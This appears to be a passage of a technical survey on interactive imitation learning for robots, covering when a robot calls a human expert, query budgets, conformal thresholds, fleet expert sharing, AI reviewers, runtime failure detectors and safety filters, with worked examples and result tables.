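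Clearance is a different kind of evidence because it comes from the expert's successful runs. However, DPIIL multiplies clearance by doubt, so if all networks agree exactly on a wrong action, doubt and the risk score are both zero, no matter how small the clearance. A safer variant might also call the expert whenever clearance is very small, but it would then ask for help in many places the policy can already handle.

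### Judging progress with a separate model

Li and colleagues propose a gate that doesn't use the policy's output at all. Reward-DAgger gives the camera images and a written description of the task to a separate model, Robometer-4B, which estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls the expert in either of two cases:

- Over a short period, progress falls steadily and by at least a set amount, for example because the gripper drops the ring.
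- Over a longer period, progress shows no clear upward trend, for example because the gripper keeps missing the ring.

Rank correlation measures the trend. It is near +1 when progress rises steadily, near −1 when it falls steadily and near 0 when it has no direction. The minimum drop keeps the robot from calling the expert when a tiny fluctuation happens to form a perfect downward trend.

This gate can detect that the ring has fallen even if every copy of the policy is confident. It also doesn't need retraining when the policy changes. Li and colleagues recorded 150 test runs of each of four simulated household tasks and checked whether the gate called the expert in failed runs but not in successful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, was at least 96% on every task. ThriftyDAgger's gate and four other methods did worse. The same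 settings then worked on four physical tasks.

Even a gate this accurate makes mistakes that add up over many runs. Suppose it catches 96% of failures and doesn't call the expert in 96% of successes. In 1,000 runs by a policy that fails 5% of the time, the gate would miss two of the 50 failures and call the expert unnecessarily 38 times. That may be an excellent result for a laundry robot, but two missed failures might be unacceptable for a robot that could cut an artery.

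A progress gate also tends to call the expert after something has gone wrong. This is early enough if the ring has landed on the table, but too late if the robot has cut the wrong tissue. The robot may also make visible progress while doing something dangerous, such as pressing a ring onto the peg hard enough to crack it. For such tasks, the robot would need another gate that predicts harm, or a force limit that works even if nobody answers a call.

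## How many expert queries a policy needs, and how a budget is set

Lowering a gate's threshold makes the robot call the expert more often. To choose the threshold, an engineer needs a unit for measuring the expert's effort and a query budget that limits how much of that effort the robot may use.

### What to count

The simplest unit for a budget is the label, which works well when the expert is a program, because each label takes about the same computing time. A person also loses time switching between other work and the robot, so the number of takeovers matters too. A budget in minutes can account for the most of a person's time, because it can include watching. In the study where people supervised three simulated robots, participants using HG-DAgger drove the robots for an average of 533 seconds but had to watch for the whole 793-second session. With ThriftyDAgger, they drove for an average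 of 365 seconds and could spend much of the remaining 260 seconds playing cards.

LazyDAgger's burden formula counts every switch between robot and expert. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues restate it in terms of takeovers:

B = C · (L + I)

C is now the number of takeovers, L is the delay in steps from switching to the robot and back, and I is the average number of actions per takeover.

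Which method takes less of the expert's time can depend on how long it takes to switch control between the robot and the expert. When a physical robot smoothed and folded fabric, SafeDAgger made 53 switches in ten attempts and the expert performed 34 actions. LazyDAgger made 21 switches and the expert performed 43 actions. If switching took no time, SafeDAgger would take the time of 34 actions and LazyDAgger 43. If each switch took as long as one action, SafeDAgger would take the time of 87 actions and LazyDAgger 64. Hoque and colleagues put the break-even point at a switch 0.28 times as long as an action. In two simulated walking tasks, it was 4.3 and 7.6 times as long.

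These totals include the expert's work on failed attempts. SafeDAgger folded the fabric in two of ten attempts and LazyDAgger in eight. Even with no delay, SafeDAgger therefore needed 17 expert actions per successful fold, and LazyDAgger needed about five.

The next table applies the formula to training on the ring task, where each method ran for 10,000 steps. In the HG-DAgger row, the expert is assumed to have watched every step and so never switched from other work.

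| Method | Takeovers | Expert actions | Burden, no delay | Burden, L = 10 | Burden, L = 100 | Success of policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 1,540 | 4,880 | 34,940 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 996 | 1,816 | 9,196 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 4,153 | 4,993 | 12,553 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 57% |

SafeDAgger takes less operator time than ThriftyDAgger only when L is below about 10 steps. When L is above about 70 steps, ThriftyDAgger takes more operator time than constant watching. If a step lasts half a second, 70 steps is 35 seconds, which an operator could easily lose by walking across a warehouse and back. LazyDAgger always takes the least operator time of the three robot-gated methods, but it produced a much weaker policy than ThriftyDAgger.

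### Turning a budget into a threshold

In ThriftyDAgger, the user sets a target α, the share of steps at which the robot may call the expert. The algorithm scores the states the policy has already visited and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With α = 1% and 5,000 past states, 50 scores would exceed the threshold.

ThriftyDAgger applies its target rate separately to doubt and predicted risk. With a 1% target on the ring task, the robot called the expert at a rate of 1.15% because of doubt and 0.79% because of predicted risk, for a total of 1.94%, almost twice the target. An engineer who wants a total of 1% could set each target to 0.5%.

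The target also doesn't limit how long takeovers last. The expert controlled the robot for 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or 42%, because an average takeover lasted 49 actions. If the expert's time is scarce, the budget should limit the total minutes of expert control as well as the number of calls.

A robot that calls the expert at a small share of steps can still call in a large share of runs. If it called independently at 1% of steps, 83% of 175-step runs would include at least one call. In practice, high scores tend to cluster, so the share of runs with a call would be lower. An engineer can control this share directly by setting the threshold from the highest score in each past run. The robot then calls in the chosen share of new runs, provided they are similar to the past ones. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) sets its threshold this way, so that the robot would have called at least once in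 about 10 of 20 earlier runs. It also matches the amount of human control time across the methods it compares, to within 5%.

Even with equal expert time, the moment of each takeover affects what the policy can learn. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the expert finish every run after taking over. An early takeover therefore uses part of the budget on actions the policy already performs well, while a late one can miss behavior the policy needs to learn. The method adjusts the threshold for calling the expert after each takeover. If the expert's first actions reverse the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late, so the method lowers the threshold. If there was no reversal and the policy would have acted like the expert, it raises the threshold. With the same number of expert actions, this produced better policies than the alternatives in most tested settings.

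Setting the threshold by quantile fixes how often the robot calls for help, regardless of the danger. ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds after every run. If a change in lighting raised all the scores, the thresholds would gradually rise too, and the robot would return to calling at about 1% of steps even though it was failing more often. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower target at night, when fewer operators are available. In a risk-sensitive task, the robot would then have to do less at night, or handle alone some of the situations in which it calls for help during the day.

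### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a quantile in a way that gives a guarantee for new cases. The engineer collects N scores, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position

m = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 10%, this is the 90th. Suppose a new score comes from the same process as the other 99. It is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten. The chance of that is 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

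The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Robot data usually violates this condition because consecutive states in a run resemble each other and retraining changes which states the policy reaches. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only how often scores exceed the threshold. If the score is a poor sign of danger, the robot can ask the expert for help at the planned rate and still miss most of its failures.

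### Adjusting to the expert during a run

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use a version that doesn't need exchangeability. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a range around each of the robot's actions that should contain the expert's action. Whenever the expert acts, the computer adjusts the width q of the range:

q ← q + (γ/p) · (miss − α)

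Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the desired miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability that the expert acts at that step. Suppose p = 1, α = 10% and γ is one centimetre. Every miss widens the range by 0.9 centimetres and every hit narrows it by 0.1. These changes balance only at nine hits per miss, which is a miss rate of 10%. Dividing by p gives more weight to expert actions at steps where the expert was unlikely to act. The miss rate approaches α in the long run for any sequence of data, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for a limited time.

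The robot calls the expert when the range becomes too wide. In the first test, a simulated arm carried a cup to a goal, and the expert intervened without being asked at about 20% of steps. When the expert switched goals, the share of steps with expert input rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The extra input helped the retrained policy adopt the new goal sooner. In a second test, a physical arm wiped a line off a whiteboard. With ConformalDAgger, it asked for much more help after the expert changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, and later learned a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

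When Zhao and colleagues changed the environment by moving the arm's starting position, but left the expert's goal alone, ConformalDAgger performed only about as well as EnsembleDAgger. This may be because the range's width, q, depends on how well the robot predicted the expert's recent actions, not on the robot's current state. If the robot enters a dangerous area where the expert hasn't acted, the range doesn't widen. The long-run guarantee also covers only the range. Zhao and colleagues hand-tuned the width that triggers a call to the expert, so the guarantee doesn't fix the number of calls or accidents.

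### Asking only after the run

If the expert's answers are needed only for teaching, the robot can finish its run first. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, do this with a method called CRSAIL:

1. The engineer clones a first policy from demonstrations and lets it run without help.
2. For each state in these runs, the computer measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labeled. A large distance means that the state is unfamiliar.
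3. Conformal calibration turns these distances into one fixed threshold.
4. After each later run, the expert labels only the states whose distance exceeds the threshold, and the engineer retrains the policy.

The experiments used α between 0.93 and 0.95, so at first the expert would label well over 90% of states. This share falls as training continues, because more of the states the policy visits are close to labeled ones. When Firouzkouhi and colleagues recalculated the threshold during training, the decline largely disappeared.

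The table shows how many labels each method requested over all of training in three simulated tasks, as a percentage of DAgger's total.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

CRSAIL used up to 96% fewer labels than DAgger while the policies earned about as much reward as the expert. ThriftyDAgger used fewer labels than CRSAIL on the hopping task. The expert usually fell after a few hops in that task, so being close to a state the expert had visited was a weaker sign that the policy would do well.

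CRSAIL gives no protection during a run, because the policy acts alone until the run ends. This is acceptable in a simulator or with a foam ring, but not with a patient. The experts were programs, which can label an isolated state from a finished run far more easily than a person can.

### The break-even price of a query

A theoretical bound can show how many queries are enough, while the comparisons so far show only how many particular methods used. Foster and colleagues counted whole episodes when they showed that interaction cannot generally beat cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels instead. In each round of their algorithm, STAGGER, the policy performs the task, the computer picks one state at random from that run, and the expert labels only that state. The computer then updates the policy before the next run.

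Apart from a small term for the confidence level, STAGGER's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

μT · log|Π| / N

where N is the number of labels and, as before, μ is the recovery cost, T the number of steps and |Π| the number of candidate policies. (Li and Zhang write H for T and B for |Π|.) Take the earlier ring example with T = 175 and μ = 5, and suppose that each step can earn a reward of 1 and that there are a million candidate policies. With the confidence term included, about 990 labels are enough to keep the loss below 10% of the maximum reward, with 95% confidence.

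Foster and colleagues' bound for behavior cloning with n demonstrations is R · log|Π| / n, leaving out constants, where R is the largest total reward. To compare the two at equal cost, suppose that one query costs c times as much as one labeled step in an ordinary demonstration. The money for N queries would then pay for cN demonstrated steps, or n = cN/T demonstrations. Substituting this into the cloning bound gives

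RT · log|Π| / (cN)

STAGGER's bound is lower if μ < R/c, which means

c < R/μ

A query therefore breaks even with cloning when it costs about R/μ times as much as a demonstrated step. In the ring example this ratio is 175/5 = 35, and cloning has the better guarantee only above it.

If one mistake can ruin the task, as cutting an artery would in surgery, μ approaches R and the break-even price falls to about 1. A query normally costs at least as much as a demonstrated step, so the guaranteed advantage disappears. This argument for querying an expert is therefore weakest in the tasks where supervision matters most for safety.

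The comparison uses only upper bounds. A method with a higher upper bound can still do better in practice, so a price above R/μ doesn't prove that queries are a waste of money. Li and Zhang also don't count the robot's own attempts. STAGGER needs one attempt per label, or about 990 in the example, many of them by poorly trained policies. In surgery, harm during those attempts could far outweigh the cost of the labels.

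### Combining demonstrations with queries

Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, discards every candidate policy that disagrees with the demonstrations, then queries the expert to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is the smaller of two bounds. One resembles the cloning bound for the demonstrations, although it can be looser, and the other is a STAGGER bound for the remaining candidates. The engineer gets the smaller bound without needing to know R or μ in advance.

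The combination can also work much better than this guarantee suggests. Li and Zhang describe a robot that travels along the edge of a cliff. A wrong action at the edge sends it over, and it can earn no further reward. Sometimes the robot slides onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The expert knows how to leave the rest area, but the demonstrations don't show this because the expert never enters it.

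Cloning can learn to follow the edge but gets stuck in the rest area. STAGGER starts without demonstrations and keeps falling off before it learns much about the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area. One mistake here can lose nearly everything, so the break-even formula does not guarantee an advantage, yet a few well-placed queries help a great deal. In a simulation of this problem, WARM-STAGGER still fell often when it started with only 200 demonstrated steps. With 3,200, it could explore safely and improved as soon as it began making queries.

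Li and Zhang also tested both algorithms on four walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. When one query used as much of the labeling budget as two demonstrated steps, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of demonstrations got the best results for the budget. The theory covers discrete actions and the simulated robots used continuous ones, so these tests don't confirm it directly.

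The theory also assumes that the expert's answer is always right. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people experienced in teleoperation, who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. According to a reference model that estimated how well each action would turn out, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A budget of 1,000 human labels may therefore contain several hundred that are no better than the policy's own actions.

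### The trade-off between safety and expert cost

The tradeoff behind a budget can be plotted as a curve, with the expert's effort per run on the horizontal axis and the harm per run on the vertical axis. At the left end, the policy works alone. At the right end, an expert watches every step, but some harm remains because people react too slowly. Changing a gate's threshold moves it along its own curve between these ends. A better gate has a lower curve, meaning less harm for the same effort.

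An operator who cares about average harm should keep buying expert time as long as the next dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of harm. If rare accidents matter more, the operator can use CVaR instead of average harm, as in the cost rule for constant watching.

Published data cover only parts of such a curve. Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with only a 1% target and left other values to future work. Their ring experiment gives one point on the curve for each of several gates. The table shows the 20 attempts with an expert available, with an assumed delay of ten steps per takeover. The HG-DAgger row again counts every step the expert watched.

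| Gate | Takeovers | Expert time per attempt (steps) | Failures in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger without doubt | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without predicted risk | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| LazyDAgger | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 27 | 35 | 0 |
| SafeDAgger | 81 | 60 | 3 |
| HG-DAgger | 23 | 121 | 0 |

LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger are poor choices here, since other gates had fewer failures and used fewer expert steps. Adding predicted risk to a gate that uses only doubt takes about eight more expert steps per attempt and prevents one failure in every ten attempts, so it is worthwhile if preventing a failure is worth more than 80 steps of the expert's time. These figures are rough because each gate worked with a different policy, and because after 20 successes in 20 attempts the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The table also shows only how reliably the robot finished,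 not how much harm it did.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues varied one method's setting, α, more systematically. On the pushing task, they trained 25 policies at each value of α and recorded how many reached 95% of the expert's reward.

| Setting | Average labels requested | Policies that reached expert level |
|---|---|---|
| CRSAIL, α = 0.5 | 167 | 64% |
| CRSAIL, α = 0.7 | 309 | 96% |
| CRSAIL, α = 0.8 | 313 | 76% |
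| CRSAIL, α = 0.9 | 456 | 96% |
| CRSAIL, α = 0.93 | 565 | 100% |
| CRSAIL, α = 0.99 | 1,223 | 100% |
| DAgger | 2,000 | 100% |

Beyond about 565 labels, this measure did not improve further. The dip at α = 0.8 suggests that the results are still quite noisy even with 25 policies per setting. The curve shows how learning varies with the number of expert labels, since the expert never intervened during a run. A safety curve for a particular robot would need the same kind of sweep, with harmful events recorded at each threshold.

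### Sharing experts across a fleet

Sending each expert to the robot that needs help most can get more safety from the same expert time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an early general treatment of this problem. The computer scores every robot in the fleet at each step and assigns free experts to the robots with the highest scores. An expert stays with a robot for a minimum time, so that assignments don't change constantly. Every correction goes into one shared dataset, which improves the policy for the whole fleet.

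They judged an assignment rule by its return on human effort:

(M/N) · total reward / (1 + human time)

where M is the number of experts and N is the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The team also tested the approach with four physical arms and two remote operators.

The best rule in Hoque and colleagues' work sends experts first to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to robots whose policy is highly uncertain, and last to robots predicted to fail soon. Early in training, it leaves failed robots without a reset so that experts can spend their time on corrections that teach the policy. This makes sense for simulated robots, which can fall without hurting anyone. A fleet working among people should probably put imminent harm first, even if some robots then stand idle for longer. Hoque and colleagues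 mention minimizing failures as a possible objective in safety-critical settings, but their return on human effort metric measures reward rather than harm.

Later systems extend the shared dataset to larger fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, describes a version of HG-DAgger that collects human takeovers from several robots to update one policy. It trains only on action chunks that a human performed entirely, and it discards the start of each takeover. Sharing data can also prevent duplicate queries, since an expert's answer about a wedged ring on one robot may make the same question unnecessary on the others. But sharing doesn't reduce the number of experts needed when several robots are in danger at once.

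### AI models as reviewers

Another way to reduce the expert's work is to let an AI model do some of it. In *WISER-RL* (2026), a GPT model takes over for the rest of the run when the policy's possible actions differ too much from each other. Li and colleagues used a second VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, as the expert in their simulated tests of Reward-DAgger, but kept a human operator for the physical robot.

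*FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-6 Astra review the actions that π0.5 proposes in four simulated household tasks. An earlier system reviewed every action chunk, but FastHarness reviews less often in stages of a task, such as grasping, where earlier reviews found few errors. It also makes random checks, and it reviews whenever the scene is unfamiliar, the robot may be in trouble, or the state is close to a remembered error. After an error, GPT-6 Astra reviews every chunk until it confirms that the robot has recovered.

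The reviewer used an average of 57.2% fewer tokens (the units of text and image data that the model processes) per run in the last five runs of each task than in the first. The average duration of a run fell from 85.5 to 52.0 minutes. The policy alone succeeded in about 32% of runs, the earlier system in 80%, and FastHarness in 97.19% on average (63 of 65 runs). The figures for the earlier system come from a separate report with only five runs per task, so the size of the improvement over it is uncertain.

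FastHarness relaxes its reviews after very little evidence. Its formula lets two of every three chunks skip review after only two reviewed successes in a new stage. A policy that fails 5% of the time in that stage has a 90% chance of passing both reviews. That risk may be reasonable when folding clothes, but a risk-sensitive task would need many more successes first. More frequent reviews would not solve every problem, either. In one failed attempt at folding clothes, GPT-6 Astra reviewed the robot's actions 20 times without starting a recovery.

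The AI reviewer is also slow. When a bottle slipped from the gripper, the robot needed 50 control steps, or two seconds of motion, to pick it up again, but the whole recovery took eight minutes. A simulator can pause while the model works, but outside simulation a glass would keep falling or a patient would keep bleeding. With delays this long, an AI reviewer can replace a human expert only where the robot can safely stop at any moment and wait for an answer.

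## Detecting failure and stopping safely when no expert can step in

When nobody answers a robot's call for help, the robot has to detect that its policy is failing and respond safely on its own. A failure detector monitors the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when it detects a failure. A fallback then takes control, for example by stopping the robot or running a simpler program.

### What a failure detector does

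At each step, a failure detector receives some combination of camera images, joint readings, the policy's planned actions and numbers from inside the policy's network. It computes a score from them that should rise as the run goes wrong, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Many of the gates used during training work similarly, but a failure detector monitors a finished policy and never receives the expert's action.

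Engineers judge a detector by its detection rate, the share of failed runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs in which it raises one. The timing of the alarm matters just as much, but many studies count an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection, even if it comes after the damage.

### Why generative policies need their own detectors

Doubt, the disagreement among several copies of a policy, is hard to interpret for flow and diffusion policies because even a single copy can produce several correct actions for the same image.

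A failure detector that measures the spread of a policy's samples can rate a bad policy as safer than a good one. Suppose a policy has to carry a ring around an obstacle. A good policy passes 5 centimetres to the left in half of its samples and 5 centimetres to the right in the other half, so the samples have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A bad policy spreads its samples evenly between these two paths, and many of them hit the obstacle, but their standard deviation is only 2.9 centimetres.

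*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead, which depends on how many options the samples cover rather than how far apart they are. If the detector sorts the sideways positions into ten one-centimetre bins, the good policy fills two bins, for an entropy of 1 bit, and the confused policy fills all ten, for 3.3 bits. The detector repeats this for every future step in a batch of sampled action chunks and adds up the results.

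### Inconsistent plans

Suppose a policy plans a chunk of 16 steps, carries out the first eight and then plans again. The second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one, so a detector can compare the two. If the old plan went left around an obstacle and the new one goes right, the robot may be about to hit it.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector called STAC that makes this comparison. STAC samples many plans each time, because two single samples could differ by chance. It uses a statistical distance to measure how much the set of plans has changed, and adds up these distances over the run. It flags a failure when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful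 runs.

A policy that stands still or confidently does the wrong thing makes plans that agree with each other, so STAC detected only 44% of such failures. Agia therefore added a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two detected 93%. When a physical robot pushed a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and the combination detected all ten, each with one false alarm in ten successful runs. The language model (GPT-4o) took 14 seconds on average to reply, so it can help only with failures that do harm slowly.

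Sampling many plans also slows large policies down. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that drawing ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long with the π0 model and 2.2 times as long with its variant π0-FAST.

### Unfamiliar observations

A detector can also check whether the robot is seeing something new. FIPER, the system that Römer and colleagues built around their entropy score, does this with two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the engineer trains the other to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match in familiar situations but differ more when the robot sees something that was not in that data.

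Novelty alone is a poor sign of failure, because a policy can often handle new situations. When Agia changed the size of the box in the box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful run.

FIPER raises an alarm only when unfamiliarity and entropy are both high over a window of recent steps. Across three simulated and two physical tasks, it detected 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter type of threshold reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, FIPER detected nearly every failure, but with the looser threshold it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

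### Features inside the policy

A policy's internal features may show signs of failure that are hard to see in its actions. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for π0-FAST during ten simulated household tasks. Features from failing runs gathered in the same region, even across different tasks. In one run, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

Their detector, SAFE, uses this pattern:

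1. Engineers run the policy on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. At each step, the computer saves the features from the network's last layer, just before the network turns them into an action.
3. A small network with one or two layers learns to give high scores in failed runs and low scores in successful ones.
4. Conformal calibration on successful runs sets a separate threshold for each moment of a run.

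SAFE's check takes less than a millisecond. In simulation, on tasks that were not in its training data, the detector scored a random failed run higher than a random successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best earlier method reached 74%. Gu and colleagues also collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a physical arm, and one version of SAFE again performed best.

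SAFE's training labels are crude, though. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels every action as part of a failure, even though most were right. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data but trains the detector to give a failed run a higher peak score than a successful one. Within a failed run, scores must also be higher on average after their sharpest jump than before it. The detector thus learns roughly when failures begin without anyone labeling the moment.

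The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks that the detectors had not trained on. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA.

| Policy and tasks | STAC | FIPER's entropy score | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 62% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 49% | 61% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, a second simulated benchmark | 59% | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, physical arm moving cubes | – | – | 80% | 91% |
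| π0.5, physical arm in a toy kitchen | – | – | 88% | 97% |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row, but on cube tasks that both detectors had trained on, SAFE scored slightly higher, at 99% to Hide-and-Seek's 97%. Both had an advantage over STAC and the entropy score because they learned from failed runs. STAC and the entropy score need only successful runs, and here they had just ten sampled plans per step. All four methods used thresholds meant to give false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which would be far too many in surgery.

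### Unexpected outcomes

If a gripper closes on tissue and pulls, the tissue should move with it. If the tissue doesn't move, the grip has probably slipped, even though each camera image looks normal by itself. A robot can detect this kind of failure with a world model, which predicts what the robot should see after its next actions.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model trained for a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The model learned from successful demonstrations to predict which image features should follow four recent images and four commanded actions.

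Measuring the distance between the predicted features and the real ones detected only 19.7% of failures with a camera on the robot's wrist. Huang and colleagues suggest that comparing against a single prediction penalizes acceptable outcomes that differ from it.

Their own score comes from running the model backward. A flow-matching model turns random noise into a prediction, so the computer can start from what the camera actually recorded and calculate which noise would have produced it. A normal outcome leads back to typical noise and an implausible one to noise far from the center of the distribution, so the score is the squared distance from that center.

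The detector was tested on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. In the other two, a physical robot pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a small tube called a shunt. With the wrist camera, the detector found 95.6% of failures and raised two false alarms in the 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera farther away, it found only 46.2% of failures, probably because that camera showed less of what happened at the tip of the instrument.

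The team deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper or covering the image with simulated blood. With the wrist camera, the detector found 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures the policy produced on its own. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the detector would catch a policy's own mistakes.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when tissue slipped out of the grip, but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

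### Why few false alarms can still mean many missed failures

Huang and colleagues set their threshold by conformal calibration on the highest scores from 19 successful runs. This limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, provided that new successful runs come from the same process.

The calibration never uses a failed run, so it can't show how many failures the detector will miss. A detector that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the same guarantee while missing 95% of failures. In the surgical study, Huang and colleagues calibrated 14 combinations of score and camera view in the same way. None of them raised false alarms in more than 7.5% of successful runs, but their detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%.

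An engineer could instead calibrate the alarm on failed runs. If the alarm sounds whenever the score reaches the lowest peak among 19 failed runs, a new failure from the same process has at most a 5% chance of going undetected. But this doesn't limit false alarms, and the next failure may be of a kind that nobody has recorded.

### When conditions change

Even the false-alarm guarantee can fail under distribution shift. New lighting might raise the score in every run, so the detector stops a robot that is working well. It might also make a failing run look like an earlier success, so no alarm sounds. In FIPER's tests, which included changed objects and starting positions, the strictest type of threshold was meant to produce false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs, but the actual rate was 13%.

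Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, prepare SAFE for such changes. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and include these runs in SAFE's training and calibration data. This improved SAFE's results in simulation and on a physical arm.

The physical results were still weak. The table shows the F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are correct and the detector finds most failures. The table also includes a detector that always raises an alarm.

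| Policy on the physical arm | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

A detector that always raises an alarm would be useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 score here because more than half of the test runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a detector correctly stays silent. SAFE still scored lower than this detector with both policies, and SAFECAST scored lower with one, probably because they missed many failures. SAFECAST also relies on engineers to guess which changes the robot will meet, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

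### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response to it works better than leaving the policy in control. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested handing control to a stronger policy. A simulated robot normally ran a VLA with 450 million parameters. When a detector using the VLA's internal features predicted failure, a policy with 4.14 billion parameters took over.

The small policy alone failed in 646 of 700 runs. Handing over to the large policy when the detector predicted failure rescued only 10.1% of these runs, but that was about twice the 5.1% rescued when handovers came at random times and used the large policy equally often.

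Interventions can also do harm. Chen cites a study of language models in which interventions based on an accurate failure predictor lowered task success by 26 percentage points, because they disrupted runs that would have succeeded. The same problem arises with a robot's fallback when failures are rare. If the surgical detector monitored a policy that fails in 1% of runs, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 25 false ones in 1,000 runs. The fallback therefore has to be safe even in runs that would have succeeded without it.

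A second learned policy may also make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both learned from similar data. A simpler backup controller avoids this. It might only brake in a straight line or pull a tool back the way it came, and an engineer can test these few behaviors much more thoroughly than a learned policy. Cao and Borrelli's racing filter uses a braking maneuver as this kind of backup.

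The robot has to switch to its backup while the backup can still succeed. A delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If the alarm comes half a metre before the curb, braking won't keep the robot on the sidewalk.

### Correcting actions with a safety filter

Besides shaping training, a safety filter can correct the policy's actions at run time. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built one for a robot arm that picks up a piece of candy or moves it into a bowl.

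The filter first calculates a score h for the current moment from three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp it. A small network adjusts their weights during the run, because the gripper unavoidably blocks the camera's view at the moment of grasping. A second network then estimates the worst score still to come:

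Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′))}

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, s′ is the next state, π is the policy, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later steps. If the scores for the remaining steps were 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, Q would be about −0.2. The average of these scores would be positive and hide the one bad step.

At each step, the filter does the following:

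1. If Q is zero or higher, the robot carries out the policy's action.
2. If Q is negative, the filter changes the action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest, then checks again.
3. If ten changes don't produce an acceptable action, the robot halts.

The filter needed examples of failure, which would have been risky to collect on the physical arm, so Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task with displaced objects and disturbed actions, and about 40% of the runs failed.

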